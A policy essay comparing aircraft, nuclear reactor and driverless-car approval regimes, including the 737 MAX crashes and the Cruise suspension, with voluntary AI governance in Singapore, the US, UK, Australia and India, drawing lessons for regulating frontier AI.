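On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

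The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for such an emergency but let the aircraft keep flying. In December its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. Its pilots had apparently cut power to the stabiliser, as instructed, but the nose was already so far down that they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. The flight data suggest that they later restored power, and MCAS activated again.

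China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. The American grounding lasted 20 months, according to Shepardson (2021). Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high reading.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and it must review new safety-critical features itself before delegating findings about them. The law also set penalties for managers who interfere with delegated employees. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including an update to the rules for new versions of old aircraft.

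### Depending on the applicant's knowledge

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the FAA's failures on "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Capture can happen without bribes or promises of jobs, because officials who learn about a product mainly from its maker tend to adopt the maker's view of what matters. Boeing knew far more about its aircraft than the FAA did, and it decided which facts to present and how to describe them.

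This dependence continued after the crashes. The Senate Commerce Committee found that, during the review to decide whether the MAX could fly again, Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure.

The inquiries disagree about how far delegation itself was to blame. The House committee thought the FAA had delegated too much. The Joint Authorities Technical Review argued that even extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator has enough experts to question the findings. On either view, reserving more decisions for officials would not have been enough, because officials themselves approved the removal of MCAS from the manual without knowing how the software had changed.

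The wider safety record is much better. The statisticians Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that an airline passenger's risk of death worldwide fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a period that includes both MAX crashes. The international team credited certification with "a major role" in this record, though most of its members worked for authorities that certify aircraft. Jet engines, better pilot training, collision warnings and the open investigation of accidents also helped. In 2018–22, the risk was more than 30 times higher in the least safe group of countries than in the safest. Certification may have made airlines safer in all of these countries, but it cannot explain the gap, because airlines everywhere fly largely the same certified designs.

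### NuScale and the cost of a reactor review

At the end of 2016, the American company NuScale Power applied for NRC certification of a small reactor that factories could build in modules. Certification approves a reactor design much as a type certificate approves an aircraft design, but a utility still needs a licence for each plant.

*Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that NuScale spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour on its application for certification, and that the review produced about 4,000 requests for information. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges applicants about $318 per hour of staff time. The technical review ended in August 2020, after about three and a half years, and certification took effect in early 2023.

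The agency and NuScale were each responsible for some of the burden. The agency's rules suited large, conventional reactors, and its staff argued with the company over which accidents were "credible" enough to need protection because nobody had defined the word. NuScale redesigned valves in the emergency cooling system during the review, so both sides had to repeat work. The $500 million also includes engineering that any careful company would have done. Dave and colleagues reconstructed a baseline advanced reactor review and estimated its labour cost at $89 million for the regulator and applicant combined. They propose to cut that cost by having AI agents exchange the information, so they have an interest in portraying the current system as slow.

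### The order to speed up the NRC

President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), blames the NRC for the shortage of new reactors. It says that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, and that only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. It argues that the agency guarded against remote risks and ignored the harm from other energy sources, such as air pollution.

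The order gives the NRC 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and the deadline can be paused only if the applicant fails to do what is required of it. Caps on the fees that the NRC can collect are meant to enforce the deadline. Unlike the American drug law of 1938, the order does not grant automatic approval when the deadline is missed. It also tells the NRC to reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation adds some risk. This would change how much safety an applicant has to prove, whereas the deadline affects only the speed of review.

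Good evidence supports the other explanation, that construction costs and financing mattered more. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors. Utilities finished two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, abandoned two partly built ones in South Carolina, and had not started the other ten by 2025. The Vogtle project cost about $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion. Its owners waited almost four years for their licences and another 12 for the second reactor to enter service. An 18-month review would have shortened those 16 years by about two and a half.

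NuScale's first planned plant, in Idaho, was cancelled in 2023, after the NRC had certified a NuScale reactor design. The plant's estimated cost had risen to $9.3 billion, and too few utilities had agreed to buy its electricity. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has also said that new plants depend on financing, supply chains, workers and a business case, as POWER Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports.

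The two explanations overlap, because safety rules also affect construction costs. Vogtle's designers had to strengthen the building around the reactor after the NRC adopted a rule on aircraft impacts. Slow reviews are also hardest on small companies, as they are in the medical device industry. Still, the unused licences are strong evidence that faster reviews alone would not have revived the industry.

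By May 2026 the NRC had granted TerraPower the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades and had finished five of 27 planned rule changes. In October it let applicants reuse test data from government demonstration reactors if they identify any differences that could affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). In November it narrowed the work of its independent safety committee to new designs and significant safety issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). That saves time on familiar designs, but someone has to recognise which issues are significant, and at Boeing, people who wanted to avoid extra scrutiny described MCAS as a minor addition.

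### What carries over to AI

The FAA's dependence on Boeing is the part of this history most relevant to AI. Frontier AI developers also know much more about their products than any government does, and a new AI regulator would lack the FAA's decades of experience. The MAX case suggests that developers should have to report changes made after a test, that examiners should test failures under realistic conditions, and that employees who find a problem should be able to tell the regulator directly.

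Aviation, nuclear power and frontier AI all have few applicants. This lets a regulator get to know each firm well, but it also makes the regulator more dependent on those firms. A costly licence can also protect them from new competitors.

Other features carry over less well to AI. An aircraft design can stay in production for decades, while developers replace or update AI models within months. A review as long as NuScale's would end after the model was obsolete, and any change to the model during the review could restart part of it. Aviation engineers can also use agreed physical tests and decades of accident data to estimate how often a part will fail. Nobody has comparable data on how often a new AI model will help someone commit a serious crime. Even in aviation, the estimates for MCAS were wrong where they depended on human behaviour, and much of the risk from AI depends on what people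 do with it.

The FAA could ground the Boeing 737 MAX when its approval proved mistaken. An AI developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

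## Cars and driverless vehicles: self-certification, type approval and permits

Car makers in the United States declare that a new model meets federal standards, and officials test cars and demand recalls once they are on sale. In the European Union and most other countries, an authority must approve a model before it can be sold, much as the FAA approves an aircraft design. California leaves ordinary cars to the federal system but requires a company to get a permit before it can operate a car without a human driver.

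### Self-certification and recall in the United States

Congress created the American system in 1966. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards for features such as brakes, lights and seat belts. A manufacturer decides how to check that its model complies, attaches a label certifying that it does, and starts selling. It doesn't have to send NHTSA any test results first.

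NHTSA buys and tests some new cars. It also investigates defects, including those that no standard covers. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell the agency within five working days, notify owners and repair the cars for free. NHTSA can order a recall if a company refuses, but companies start most recalls themselves, sometimes under pressure from an investigation.

This system gets new designs to buyers quickly, but it relies on someone connecting accidents with their cause. General Motors sold cars whose ignition switches could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. Some of its engineers knew of the problem by 2004, and NHTSA staff twice considered a formal investigation without opening one. The company did not recall the cars until 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

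Recalls are faster for software. In June 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. The vehicles stayed in service but avoided freeways until Waymo could update their software.

### Type approval in Europe

A manufacturer that wants to sell a car model in the EU applies to a national approval authority of its choice, such as the RDW in the Netherlands. A testing organisation designated by the authority examines sample vehicles, and the authority checks that the factory can build identical copies. Every member state must then accept the approval. More than 50 countries can also recognise each other's approvals of vehicle systems and parts under a 1958 United Nations agreement, which the United States has not joined.

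Manufacturers choose the approval authority and pay for the tests, so they can look for a lenient authority. Approval can also fail when a product behaves differently under test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. European authorities approved the cars, as did the US Environmental Protection Agency, because exhaust emissions are an exception to American self-certification. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, and in 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million vehicles contained the software.

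The EU responded by adding checks after sale. Since September 2020, member states have had to carry out at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered. The European Commission can also order recalls and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

### California's permits, step by step

In the United States, federal standards apply to cars, while the states license drivers. No federal standard sets a driving test for software, so California requires companies to get permits for self-driving cars from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). To carry passengers, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates charter transport. The mileage figures in the table are for ordinary light vehicles.

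| Step | Main requirements | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver (DMV) | Trials under controlled conditions, trained test drivers, $5 million of financial cover, a safety case | Test on public roads with a person in the driver's seat, without charging fares |
| Testing without a driver (DMV) | 50,000 miles of testing with a driver, an updated safety case, a plan for dealing with emergency services | Test with the driver's seat empty, without charging fares |
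| Driverless deployment (DMV) | 50,000 miles of driverless testing, a safety case, data on collisions, hard braking and stranded vehicles | Operate outside a test programme |
| Passenger service (CPUC) | A charter permit and the matching DMV permit; for driverless rides, a passenger safety plan | Offer free rides under a pilot permit or paid rides under a deployment permit |

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The safety case must cover 14 topics, including how the company tests the software, what remote staff do when a car gets stuck, and how the company investigates incidents. The DMV can ask outside experts to review it.

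The safety case matters because the required mileage is weak evidence of safety. American drivers have roughly two police-reported crashes per million miles. A system with five times that crash rate would average one crash in the 100,000 miles of testing, and would have more than a one-in-three chance of completing them without a crash.

A company applying to deploy autonomous vehicles in California pays a fee of $3,275, far below what the FDA charges to review a high-risk medical device. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, officials have 30 business days to tell the company whether its application is complete. They must approve it if the company has supplied everything required and its testing satisfies them that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". The rules set no deadline after which approval is automatic, and an application that still needs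 information or corrections expires after a year. A company that is refused can ask for a hearing, but the DMV's director or an officer the director appoints conducts it.

CPUC approval can add months. CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* shows that Cruise, controlled by General Motors, applied for permission to run a driverless passenger service in November 2021 and received it in June 2022. Waymo applied in December 2022 and received permission in August 2023. The DMV approved a large expansion of Waymo's territory in November 2025, but the CPUC did not decide on the related passenger safety plan until August 2026 (CPUC 2026).

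Companies can hold permits for several steps at once. Nuro began testing its planned robotaxi on roads with safety drivers in December 2025 and obtained a driverless testing permit in May 2026, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. It also holds a CPUC pilot permit for rides with a safety driver, according to Future Transport-News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service*. Tesla's ride service in California does not count as autonomous, so it operates under the same kind of charter permit as a limousine company. Road to Autonomy notes that Tesla therefore does not have to file the safety reports required of Waymo.

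### The 2026 revision

California's original deployment rules, adopted in 2018, required manufacturers to get a permit, but much of the evidence for it resembled a self-declaration. The manufacturer had to certify that it had tested its vehicles and was "satisfied" that they were safe, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018).

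The DMV published a draft revision in April 2025 and adopted the final rules a year later. Companies must still certify that their vehicles are safe, but they must also submit the safety case, which officials examine. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, notes that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", which gives the DMV wide discretion. The revision also opened the state to heavy driverless trucks, which need ten times as many test miles at each stage.

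Besides collisions, companies with deployment permits now report miles driven, system failures and stranded vehicles every quarter. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that companies must direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message.

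A company needs new approval from the DMV, and normally 25,000 more test miles, for seven kinds of change. These include a new area, a new type of road, a new vehicle model, longer operating hours and an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed. Ordinary updates to the driving software don't need new approval, so the company can keep changing the system after the DMV has approved where and how it drives. This spares the DMV from reviewing every version, but the software on the road may differ considerably from the software used for the test miles.

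### The Cruise collision and suspension

On 10 August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand their paid driverless services in San Francisco. The city had asked the commission to impose safety requirements first, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023). About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and the company agreed.

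On the night of 2 October, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to seven miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met officials the next day. Fortune (2024) reports, from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, that Cruise intended to play the full video but connection problems sometimes prevented this, and that its staff never told the officials the car had dragged the woman. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging. The DMV stated in its suspension order (published by the CPUC, 2023) that it had not seen the part of the video showing the dragging and had learned of it from another agency.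 It received the full footage on 13 October.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It said that the vehicles were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still legally test vehicles with a human driver. It soon stopped driverless operations across the country, and two weeks after the suspension it recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

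Quinn Emanuel found poor judgment and a "passive, nontransparent approach" to regulators but no intentional deception by Cruise's leaders. Cruise had hired the firm, and Stanford CIS (2024) notes that some employees were unavailable for interviews, partly because of layoffs. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000.

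Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company cut 900 jobs, about a quarter of its workforce, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it, and moved Cruise's technical work to driver assistance. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension damaged Cruise badly, but it was probably not the only reason GM left the business.

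The first approvals had not revealed how the car would behave with a person trapped underneath, which is too rare to expect in a test programme. Once that danger was known, the DMV stopped the cars by suspending Cruise's permits, without waiting for a court to find the company liable. The suspension also gave Cruise a strong reason to investigate its own conduct and publish the results. But the DMV took 22 days to act and, like the FAA with Boeing, depended on the company for the facts. It got them sooner than the FAA did, but only because another agency had seen more of the evidence.

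### Restricting Waymo on freeways

The 2026 rules let the DMV limit a company's fleet, hours, roads or weather conditions without suspending its whole permit. The limit can take effect immediately if the DMV finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before officials can finish investigating.

The DMV used this power against Waymo on 11 November 2026, when it barred the company's cars from California freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 despite earlier corrective measures, and that another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction incident caused no injuries or collisions. It paused freeway rides in its other markets too, although the order applied only to California. Potter,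 in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts the ban as the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in the state that year.

Under the restriction, Waymo's cars kept running on city streets. A regulator can impose a limit like this early more easily than a full suspension, which could close a business and strand its customers. It is up to Waymo to show that it has corrected the problem, and the DMV will then lift the limit.

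### Automated driving under other systems

Federal guidance encourages developers of automated vehicles to publish safety self-assessments. Covington notes that these are voluntary, that NHTSA neither approves nor comments on them, and that they tend to be general descriptions. Since 2021, however, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes.

A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may be unable to meet standards written for human drivers. Its maker can ask NHTSA for an exemption, which covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Road to Autonomy reports that Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, received one in July 2026 and has started paid rides in Las Vegas. Zoox still needs California's permission to charge for rides in that state.

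European authorities approve driver-assistance systems before sale, even though a human remains responsible for the driving. Since 2024 a United Nations regulation has covered systems that steer and brake continuously. The system must pass track and road tests, and the manufacturer must show how it manages safety and report on the system's performance after release. If existing rules don't cover a technology, one country can provisionally approve it for its own territory, and other countries can choose to accept that approval.

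Tesla released a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software to some American customers in October 2020 without needing federal approval. European customers were still waiting for the system in late 2025. In February 2023, Tesla recalled the software in about 363,000 vehicles because, among other faults, cars could go straight on from a lane marked for turning. Tesla's own safety figures compare different kinds of roads and cars, so they can't show whether Europe's wait prevented more injuries than it caused.

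The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds another approval on top of type approval. The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a human monitoring it. The safety standard must be at least that of "careful and competent human drivers". A company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives for as long as the authorisation lasts, and a vehicle that travels with nobody ready to take over also needs a licensed operator.

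The Act combines approval of the product with a licence for the firm. It makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information, which addresses the conduct at issue in the Cruise case. Officials can fine a company or suspend its authorisation, and independent inspectors can investigate incidents without assigning blame. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. In 2025 it announced that small pilots of driverless taxis and buses could start from spring 2026 under a separate permit.

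### Evidence on safety

Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers on similar streets. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo studied 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. They compared the crashes Waymo reported to NHTSA with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas, adjusting for where Waymo drives and for minor crashes that people don't report. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death, though the second figure is less certain because such crashes are rare.

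Researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re instead used liability claims, which don't depend on police reports. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injury over 25.3 million miles. The researchers would have expected 78 and 26 at the rate for human drivers in the same areas.

Waymo employees took part in both studies, but the data came partly from outside sources, and the differences are too large to be explained by small errors in the adjustments. The results do not settle the risk of death, because at the average American rate human drivers would have caused fewer than one fatal crash in 56.7 million miles. The first study also covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about the freeway problems of 2026.

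These studies also don't show that California's permits made Waymo safer. Much of the mileage came from Phoenix, and Arizona requires little more than written certifications from companies. Waymo may have tested carefully for its own reasons, including fear of a crash like Cruise's, but permits may matter more for a less careful company.

No good evidence shows that type approval produces safer cars than self-certification. The United States has about 12 road deaths a year per 100,000 people and the EU fewer than five, but Canada also uses self-certification and has about five. Differences in speed, drink-driving, vehicle size and distance driven can explain much of the gap. In 2015 researchers at the University of Michigan and Sweden's Chalmers University compared cars built to each set of standards. European models protected people better in front and side collisions, and American models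 protected them better in rollovers. But the researchers compared the content of the standards, and a country can adopt a stricter crash test under either system.

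## Governments that chose voluntary guidance

Several governments have decided that most AI needs less regulation than either self-certification or type approval, both of which bind car makers by law. Singapore, the United Kingdom, Australia and India publish advice for firms and rely mainly on existing law to punish harm. Even the American review of frontier models that began in 2026 is formally voluntary.

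### The case for guidance

Officials who write voluntary guidance can describe current practice in detail, admit that experts disagree, and correct the text a few months later, whereas legislators writing binding rules have to define terms that a court can apply and guess which tests will still make sense in five years. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares AI policy in eight jurisdictions and notes that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than legislation.

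Guidance also suits a government that doesn't yet know how to judge a system. The FDA could judge eye-screening software because specialists already agreed on how to grade damage to a retina. Nobody has an equivalent standard for an AI system that books travel or answers legal questions. Because guidance is voluntary, a firm can replace a poor recommended test with a better one, and officials can't wrongly block a release.

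Existing law still applies when an AI system causes harm. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's answers, and applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation.

This argument is weaker where the harm is hard to see or too large to pay for. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1984 that the threat of a lawsuit gives a firm too little reason to take care if victims are unlikely to sue or the damage would exceed the firm's assets. Air Canada's passenger knew what had happened, and the airline could easily pay. But an applicant rejected by a hiring tool may never learn why, and a company that contributed to a catastrophe could not compensate everyone it hurt.

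### From recommendation to test in Singapore

On 22 January 2026 Singapore launched guidance on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, such as updating a customer database or making a payment. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the guidance, published a revised version four months later, on 20 May, after comments from more than 60 companies. By comparison, California took a year to get from a draft of its new driverless car rules to the final text.

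One recommendation in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is to test agents before deployment. For the basic methods, IMDA refers firms to a second document, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which covers applications built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The kit deals with five risks, including bias in decisions, and uses a hiring tool as its main example of that risk. A vendor that followed it would work through these steps:

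1. List the characteristics that should not affect the result, such as sex, race and religion, and set a pass mark before seeing any scores.
2. Assemble realistic CVs from each group and label every candidate as qualified or unqualified.
3. Run the tool on the CVs and compare its mistakes across groups, which IMDA calls parity testing.
4. Change one detail, such as "female" to "male" on an otherwise identical CV, and count how often the decision changes. IMDA calls this perturbation testing.

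The third step can reveal bias that New York City's impact ratio does not show. Suppose a vendor tests a tool on 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group is qualified. The tool recommends 45 of the 50 qualified men and five of the unqualified men, compared with 35 of the 50 qualified women and ten of the unqualified women. This means it recommends 50 per cent of the men and 45 per cent of the women, an impact ratio of 0.9, which looks acceptable. But it recommends 90 per cent of the qualified men and only 70 per cent of the qualified women. IMDA describes several such measures and warns that no tool can satisfy all of them at once, so the vendor has to decide which errors matter most.

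The Taiwanese start-up Mind Interview, whose software scores candidates' answers to interview questions, took part in a Singaporean testing pilot. An outside firm, Asenion, created fictional candidates who gave the same answers but differed in sex and race, then checked the results against the four-fifths rule of thumb. Mind Interview wanted to show that its product complied with New York's law, so at least one of the pilot's voluntary tests took place partly because of a foreign law.

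The guidance on agents also includes a check on the people who supervise them. If recruiters must approve an agent's shortlist, IMDA suggests recording how often they reject or change its choices and how long they take, because a reviewer who almost never disagrees may be approving everything without reading it.

This guidance is more specific than most legislation, but the vendor decides what counts as a pass. IMDA rejects a universal pass mark because a medical application needs more accuracy than a shop's chatbot. It also lets a firm lower its mark after the test if it can justify the change, for example because a human will review the results. No official has to see that justification. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that firms are still legally accountable for what their agents do.

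The kit also contains an error that shows why ease of revision matters. It states that roughly 10,000 test prompts would detect a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence. But 10,000 independent prompts would reveal such a failure only about 63 per cent of the time, and a firm would need about 92,000 for 99.99 per cent confidence. IMDA can correct the figure in the kit's next version. If the figure were in a statute, firms could comply and still miss such failures until the legislature amended it.

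### The NIST framework

IMDA aligned its kit with the best-known American guidance, the AI Risk Management Framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards, published it in January 2023. The framework groups its advice under four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Under these, a company decides who is responsible for AI risks, works out where a system will operate and whom it could hurt, tests the system, and deals with the most serious problems first.

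NIST's framework is much more general than Singapore's kit. On bias, its main text recommends evaluating fairness and documenting the results, but sets no metric or pass mark. In July 2024, NIST added a companion document on generative AI, with suggested actions for 12 risks. NIST issues no certificates of compliance with the framework, so a company can claim to follow it without anyone having checked.

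Governments can also revise guidance for political reasons. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, a change that required no vote in Congress.

### The United Kingdom's five principles

The British government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. It left the existing regulators of medicines, finance, data protection and other fields to interpret the principles for the products they already oversaw, and did not propose a new AI regulator.

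Ministers called this approach proportionate because the rules would depend on how a system was used. In their example, a chatbot that sorts questions for an online clothes shop should face lighter rules than similar software that helps diagnose patients. They also feared that "rigid and onerous" legislation would slow innovation and make it harder for the government to respond to new technology. They expected to give regulators a legal duty at a later date to consider the principles, if experience showed the need. In February 2024 the government promised £10 million to build regulators' expertise and accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate, once the risks were better understood.

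Voluntary guidance works best where a regulator already has enforcement powers. In November 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, reported on its audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed people's sex and ethnicity from their names. The office made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them fully or in part. The companies had agreed to the audits, but they knew the office could fine them for breaking the law.

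Other fields have no such regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warned in 2023 that large parts of the economy were unregulated or only partly regulated. It gave the example of recruitment, which no regulator monitors comprehensively, although the data protection office can examine how a hiring tool uses personal information.

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, repeated the aim without naming a bill, and ministers then postponed the legislation. In a survey current to 15 August 2026, Prabhakar and colleagues still describe the United Kingdom as relying on existing sectoral regulators. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but no law requires developers to give it access.

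### Australia's abandoned guardrails

Australia came closer to binding rules. On 5 September 2024, the government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails" and also proposed ten mandatory ones for AI in high-risk settings and for the most capable general-purpose models. The first nine guardrails were essentially the same in both documents. They covered accountability, risk management, data quality, testing, human control, notice to users, a way to challenge decisions, information for other firms in the supply chain, and record-keeping.

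The tenth guardrail in the voluntary standard asked firms to consult the people their systems affect. The tenth guardrail in the mandatory version would instead have required firms to prove, through a conformity assessment, that they had met the other nine. That proof would have been the main new burden for a hiring vendor already following the standard.

The government dropped the plan on 2 December 2025. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* reports that the country will build on existing law instead of creating the guardrails. The Australian Government's *National AI Plan* (2025) argues that Australian law is largely technology-neutral, that existing regulators understand their own sectors best, and that businesses need certainty. It cites a Treasury review which found that buyers of AI products have the same strong consumer protections as buyers of other goods. The Productivity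 Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had urged it in August 2025 to pause the guardrails until reviews of existing law were complete.

Governments that rely on existing law can still require approval for some AI systems. In Australia, for example, software that diagnoses disease still falls under the medical device regulator. The decision to rely on existing law mattered more for products such as hiring tools, which have no dedicated regulator to approve them.

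The legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called Australia's decision to put mandatory AI guardrails on hold "a major reversal". Other critics told the trade publication IDM (*AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*) that it left organisations exposed when they automate important decisions, while supporters welcomed the emphasis on innovation. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, says business got what it wanted, though the plan also met some union demands about workers' role in introducing AI.

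The plan itself partly supports the critics. Ministers called existing law a sound foundation while they were still reviewing how it applied to AI in health care and modernising the Privacy Act. However, they set up an AI Safety Institute to test models and advise regulators, and regulators are to tell the institute about gaps in the law. The Australian Government promises that it "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proves necessary.

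### India's two-week permission rule

India briefly used an advisory to demand something close to a licence. In February 2024, a journalist asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and its answer angered the government. On 1 March, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent the advisory to online platforms. *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (Internet Governance Project, 2024) links the advisory to the Gemini episode and the approaching national election.

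MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) required anyone offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI to Indian users to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" and label such systems as fallible. The ministry wanted immediate compliance and a status report within 15 days, and it warned of prosecution under the Information Technology Act and criminal law.

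The advisory did not define "unreliable", although every language model makes mistakes. It also did not explain how to apply for permission, what evidence to send or how long a decision would take. Its legal force was doubtful because, as IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* explains, advisories are not binding rules under Indian law. A cautious company could still have treated it as a ban, because the warning of prosecution came from the ministry that oversees the sector.

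Start-ups protested that the requirement would damage Indian AI, according to Mondaq's *AI in the Spotlight*. Within days a minister said it applied only to large platforms, not to start-ups. On 15 March, the day before the status reports were due, the ministry replaced the advisory. Lexplosion's *MeitY publishes revised advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries* reports that the new version dropped the requirements to obtain permission and submit a status report. It kept the advice on labelling. Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) reports that the ministry sent the new version to eight large platforms.

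Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, treats the reversal as evidence of agility. The ministry corrected its mistake far faster than a legislature could have, but it had also made the mistake quickly, without consulting the firms that would have needed permission or deciding how to grant it. The procedures that make legislation slow might have exposed those gaps before the ministry issued the advisory.

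In November 2025 the ministry published the India AI Governance Guidelines, which advise against a separate AI law for now. Their seven principles include "innovation over restraint", and they recommend voluntary measures, a national database of AI incidents and a group of officials to coordinate policy. The labelling advice, however, became binding in February 2026, when the government amended its rules for online platforms to require labels on realistic AI-generated images, audio and video.

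### Whether firms keep voluntary promises

The main objection to voluntary guidance is that firms will ignore it. The best evidence on this comes from outside assessments of how well leading AI companies have kept their promises to governments.

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies accepted eight commitments negotiated by the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, to report their limitations publicly, and to protect model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy of the model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into specific criteria and scored each company on its public disclosures. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The average for the security of model weights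 was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

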